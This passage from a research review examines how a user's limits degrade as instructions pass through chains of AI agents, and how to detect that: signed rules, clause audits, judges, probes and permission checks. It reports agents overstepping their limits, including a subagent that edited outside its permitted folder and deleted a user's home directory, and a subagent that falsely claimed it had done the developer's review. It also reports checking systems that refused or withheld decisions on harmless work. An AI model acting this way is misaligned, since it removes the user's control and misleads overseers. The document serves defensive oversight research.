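Li and colleagues propose a system that does not depend on the agent's willingness to follow a rule. In what they call Constraint State Governance, each safety rule becomes a signed record. It contains a hash of the rule's wording, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the wording. It also contains a test that a program can run, the work the rule covers, its priority, an expiry time and a version number. Before any critical action, such as deleting a file or merging code, a program goes through these steps:

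1. Check that the agent is working from the current rules.
2. Check that the agent has a valid permission that covers the effects of the action.
3. Check that the action would not send sensitive information somewhere the rules forbid.
4. Run the test for every rule in force.
5. Check for any evidence the rules require, such as an approval.
6. Allow or block the action, and record the decision and the reason in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

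In Li and colleagues' example, an agent repairing a login fault could submit a change to the login code, backed by a failing login test. The program would block a command to delete that test. If the program couldn't predict what a command would do, it would send it for repair, run it in isolation or refer it to a person.

The system can guarantee that every critical action obeyed the rules only if all such actions go through the check and every test correctly expresses its rule. Li and colleagues tried a reduced version on their 4,979 recorded runs. A filter on final answers left the rate of leaks between agents unchanged at 68.8% of runs, while checking each transfer of information reduced it to 3.3%. The strictest policy also removed all the permitted information, while a better-tuned one kept all of it and let forbidden information through in 1.7% of runs. Because the runs were recordings,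 the agents could not react to a blocked message. The trial also left out delegated permissions, so the part of the system that would protect the developer's folder limit is still a proposal.

The main weakness is that someone must translate each rule into a test. Here is how that might work for the login bug.

| The developer's sentence | A test that a program could run | What the test could miss |
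|---|---|---|
| "Fix the login bug." | All the login tests pass | A fault that no test covers |
| "Edit nothing outside the auth folder." | Every changed file is in the auth folder | A command that changes a live database instead of a file |
| "Show me the change before you merge it." | The developer's signed approval matches the version to be merged | An approval the developer gave after reading only half the change |

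The two limits translate fairly well, but the aim does not. A system that enforced "all the login tests pass" as if it were the developer's goal would itself cause drift.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured how well models make such translations. In their invented office tasks, an orchestrator read a request with two mandatory requirements and recorded each as an exact quotation with a formal test. A program discarded any item whose quotation was not in the request, signed the remaining list, and later ran the tests on the final decision.

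The small model Qwen3-8B correctly translated 85.1% of the requirements, but only 70.4% of the items on its lists were correct. An item can therefore quote a requirement exactly and still test for the wrong thing. Even without interference, 14.6% of runs ended in a decision that broke a requirement. When the researchers supplied correct lists, no such decision got through.

When an intermediary altered the list of rules on its way to other agents, bad decisions went through in 79.2% of runs if the list was unsigned and in none if it was signed. But a signature can't correct a rule that a model has already mistranslated, and a misleading line added before signing greatly increased bad decisions in all three models of the main study. An extra check before signing blocked these attacks but also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests.

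The signed lists had other drawbacks. With Qwen3-8B and no interference, the system using them declined to decide in 39.6% of runs. It made correct decisions no more often than a system with an ordinary structured handoff and no checks. That simpler system let bad decisions through in 56.2% of runs. With two other small models, signed lists led to slightly more bad decisions than structured handoffs without interference. Stronger models would probably translate more accurately, but the study doesn't show by how much.

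A program is a better checker than a model when a correct test exists. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program flagged 78.7%, compared with 59.0% for a model, and it also raised fewer false alarms.

### Comparing each clause with the original

Many instructions have no reliable formal test, so a person or a model has to split the request into clauses and look for each one in the text that the next agent will work from. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each clause as "preserved", "weakened" or "absent". A clause counts as weakened if the new text widens a permission or treats a condition as already met. The "weakened" category matters because Sun and colleagues found that a handoff can mention an issue and still turn a requirement into a suggestion.

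A checker should also trace the new text back to the request to find additions. The quotation rule in *Signed but Not Safe* does this mechanically, since an invented requirement has no matching words in the request. In an ordinary brief, a writer could keep a useful addition but label it as an assumption.

The table applies the comparison to the login bug. The developer's request has three clauses and passes through four invented handoffs.

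| Handoff | Text after the handoff | Fix the bug | Auth folder only | Show before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model summarises the orchestrator's context | "Fix the login bug. Edit only the auth folder. Show the developer the change before merging." | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The orchestrator briefs a subagent | "Fix the login bug. Try to keep edits in the auth folder. Do not merge; return the change for the developer to review." | Kept | Weakened | Kept |
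| 3. A model summarises the subagent's context | "Fixing the login bug. The cause is a clock function in the shared folder. Next: correct it, run the tests, return the change for the developer to review." | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| 4. The subagent reports to the orchestrator | "Login works again and all tests pass. I have reviewed the change and it is ready to merge." | Kept | Lost | Weakened |

The aim survives all four handoffs, so testing whether users can log in would reveal no problem. A search for "auth folder" would find the phrase in the second text, even though "try to keep" has turned a ban into a preference. A search for "review" would also find a match in the fourth, even though the subagent has replaced the developer's review with its own. Attaching a tracer code to each clause would have the same weakness, because the code can survive even when the clause has been weakened.

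The audit also shows why each text should be compared with the original rather than with the text before it. The third text drops only a mild preference from the second, which a reviewer might reasonably let pass, but it has lost a prohibition that was in the developer's request.

Finding the handoff where an instruction was weakened or lost shows what to repair. The folder limit was first weakened in the brief, so the orchestrator should restore the developer's sentence there. The approval step is easier to save because the orchestrator's own summary still includes the instruction to show the developer the change. The orchestrator can therefore reject the subagent's claim that the change is ready to merge.

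A developer who has time to check only one delegation should usually choose the first. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, more than 70% of the losses happened there, even in systems with three levels of supervisors.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A model that writes a summary has to predict what the agent will need. Once the agent starts working from the summary, its behaviour can't reveal a mistake, because its new steps follow from the mistaken text. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent continue from the full context while a model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime, and checks whether the summary supports the agent's plan and contains the facts and limits those steps relied on. If not, a model repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

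In one failure of ordinary compaction, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it. An agent working from the full context would have left the second file alone, and a judge could have noticed the conflict.

Slipstream raised success rates by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on software repairs and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web research. In the configuration the researchers tested, letting the agent continue without the judge saved time but did not improve accuracy, so the gain there came from the judge. The judge rejected 5.4% to 8.5% of the summaries in coding and a smaller share in web research. A judge with only 2 billion parameters kept most of the benefit.

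The method can miss the loss of a limit that matters only at the end of a task. In coding, the agent took an average of 3.7 steps while the model wrote the summary, and most of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour showed up within those steps. But if the summary dropped "Show me the change before you merge it" while the agent was still tracing the bug, the judge might have no reason to object. Chen, Pan and colleagues also measured success at tasks, not obedience to limits, and used fairly small models that compacted their contexts very often.

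### Reading the instructions back

The agent could also restate its instructions to the principal before it starts, much as a pilot repeats a clearance to air traffic control. The principal, the only party who knows what the request meant, can then check whether the instructions match it.

The subagent should write the read-back from the brief alone, because an orchestrator that still has the developer's messages could restate them perfectly even after sending a faulty brief. In the audit, the subagent might write, "I will fix the login bug, keep to the auth folder where I can, and return the change for your review." The developer would have a good chance of noticing "where I can".

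Having agents read their instructions back to the principal is still a proposal, and there is no good measurement of how many lost limits it would catch. It also takes the principal's time. A developer might read one of these messages carefully but approve the fiftieth without looking, so the method seems best suited to the start of a long task and to irreversible actions.

### Testing what the agent does

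A behavioural probe checks whether a clause still affects the agent. The tester copies the agent's context after a handoff, gives the copy a situation in which breaking the clause would be convenient, and records what it does. The tester uses a copy so that the probe doesn't remind the working agent of the clause.

Wang and colleagues built probes of this kind from real software issues. In one issue, a user had asked the agent to ignore certain error messages. The probe described a console full of those errors and asked whether ignoring them or changing the code to hide them was correct "given your instructions". That wording could prompt a model to look for an instruction it would otherwise have overlooked, so a probe in which the agent simply acts is a harder and more realistic test.

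For the login bug, the tester could give copies of the subagent a fault whose easiest repair is in the shared folder. Suppose the copies stay inside the auth folder in 6 of 20 runs when nobody has told them about the limit, in 9 of 20 with the weakened brief, and in 18 of 20 with the developer's own sentence. By the formula for effective retention, the brief has preserved only a quarter of the limit's effect:

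(45 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.25

If a subagent fails a probe, the tester still has to find out whether the fault lies with the subagent or with the model that wrote its brief. One way is to have several models write briefs from the same request and give all the briefs to the same subagent. If the failures depend on which model wrote the brief, a better subagent may not solve the problem. Chen took this approach when exchanging summaries between models.

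Having a different model carry out the work can reveal that the user's limits were lost in the handoffs, even when the original model behaves well. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol lead teams of agents on office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions, such as sending a letter. In teams with supervisors, the user's limit weakened or disappeared in about half the runs, whether the agents below the leader ran on Sol or on the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. Teams made up entirely of Sol took a forbidden action in 1.0% of runs, compared with 24.9% when Nano carried out the work. A developer who tested only the all-Sol team would have thought its handoffs were safe.

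### Judging actions against the principal's own request

The subagent in the audit could edit the shared folder and still satisfy its latest instructions, because its summary included an instruction to do so. To show that the edit is a violation, someone has to compare it with what the developer asked for. A list of changed files is enough to check the folder limit, and the developer's approval of the exact version is enough to check the merge, so neither check depends on what the agents told one another.

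Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorised. Checking the planned deletion against the request could have caught the mismatch before any files were lost.

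Xu and colleagues tested such a check on 600 simulated office tasks with six combinations of models. A separate agent read only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It decided which tools the other agents could use immediately, which needed the user's approval, and which were off limits. The system kept these decisions outside the chain of agents and checked every tool call against them.

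They also tested the alternative of passing the permissions down the chain, where each agent could narrow them but never widen them.

| | Check against the original request | Permissions passed down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Fewer in all six combinations | None |
| Necessary calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Largest change in tasks completed | 4.5 percentage points | 36.3 percentage points |

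Checking against the original request lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. Passing permissions down stopped every forbidden action but also much of the useful work. Agents could not predict what the next agent would need, so they narrowed its permissions too far. This is a serious practical problem for credentials that each agent can narrow but never widen, because they don't ensure that an agent keeps the authority the principal gave it.

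The tasks had no real user, and in the main runs the system automatically approved every request for confirmation. The results therefore can't show how people would cope with the interruptions. Each task also had one fixed request, so the experiment did not cover changes of plan.

### How far to trust a clean result

Suppose the developer tests the handoff to the subagent 60 times and the folder limit survives every time. The true rate of loss could still be about 5%. If it were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no losses would be:

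0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

A test with no losses doesn't rule out a loss rate that would produce the same result almost one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, if a clause of the principal's instructions survives all *n* independent trials, the true loss rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A developer would need about 300 trials without a loss to bring this limit down to 1%. Small loss rates matter in a chain, because a 5% chance of losing the clause at each of four handoffs adds up to a 19% chance of losing it overall. Repeated runs from the same summary or brief don't count as independent trials of the model that wrote it.

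A judge model introduces its own errors. Suppose it detects 90% of lost clauses and correctly passes 95% of intact ones, and that 5% of clauses are lost. For 2,000 clauses, the results would be:

| | Judge reports a loss | Judge reports no loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lost clauses | 90 | 10 |
| 1,900 intact clauses | 95 | 1,805 |

Only 90 of the 185 alarms, about half, are correct. The judge flags losses in 9.25% of clauses, almost twice the true rate. Intact clauses far outnumber damaged ones, so even this judge's small error rate produces many false alarms.

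A judge's alarms are less reliable when lost constraints are rare. In 132 cases labelled by people, Xu and colleagues' judge found 83.3% of the lost or weakened constraints, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that about 60 of the cases were real losses, a far higher share than most developers would see. If only 5% of constraints were lost, about 61% of the same judge's alarms would be correct, though this estimate is rough because it rests on just two false alarms.

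One remedy is to treat an alarm as a reason to check the text, not as a verdict. The judge could also quote the words that preserve each clause, and a program could confirm that those words appear in the text. A person would then read only a short quotation to decide whether "try to keep" means the same as "edit nothing outside".

Some published tools are meant to detect drift by tracking an agent's behaviour over time, but the evidence for them can be weaker than it looks. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, including how consistently an agent answers and which tools it uses. It reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when agents drift, but all 847 workflows were simulated, with models represented only by assumed "behavioral characteristics". The figures therefore follow from the design of the simulation and can't show how often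 real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

Fernandez (2026) rightly points out in *From Admission to Invariants* that a program checking each action separately can miss a gradual change, because every action may be permitted while the overall pattern moves away from what the principal expected. For example, an agent told to fix one bug could slowly rewrite the whole login system without leaving the auth folder. Fernandez's monitor compares an agent's behaviour with a record of its early behaviour, measured by its mix of tools, the riskiness of its actions and the depth of delegation.

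Fernandez tested this monitor on simulated tool choices, a stream of events sent through an automation service, and an agent program with a mock model that picked tools by a preset rule. Tests with live language models were left for later. In the 300-step simulations, the monitor reached its alarm threshold about 80 to 210 steps after the change began.

Both monitors would also work poorly in the login example. They compare an agent with its own early behaviour, so a subagent that began with a faulty brief would look stable. A single merge without approval would hardly change the mix of tools the agent uses. A legitimate change of task might also set off a false alarm.

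### Intent that nobody wrote down

Comparing texts can't reveal a wish that the developer never wrote down. If the developer assumed that the agent would not upgrade a shared library but never said so, all three clauses could survive every handoff and the developer could still object to the result.

The principal can reduce this gap before delegating. The untested advice in *AM-Bench* includes naming the data an agent may read, the operations it may perform and the changes that need approval. For example, a principal can let an agent read a report without letting it open the records behind it. The benchmark also distinguishes between a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change. A developer who writes only "sort out the login bug" could want any of the three.

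Nobody can list every limit in advance, so the agent also has to identify the choices the request leaves open. For this, a read-back is more useful than comparing clauses because it can include the agent's assumptions: "You did not mention the session library. I plan to leave its version unchanged." The developer can correct this assumption in a few seconds, and the answer becomes an explicit instruction that later checks can include.

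An agent that asked about every open choice would defeat the purpose of delegating. It could instead make small, reversible choices itself and ask before sending, deleting, merging or paying for anything. That rule would have addressed the complaint of the students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them a preview. Afterwards, a principal could review a list of the agent's actions and the finished work, and mark any action they would not have authorised. This would turn an unstated expectation into a written limit for the next task, though it would not undo an email already sent.
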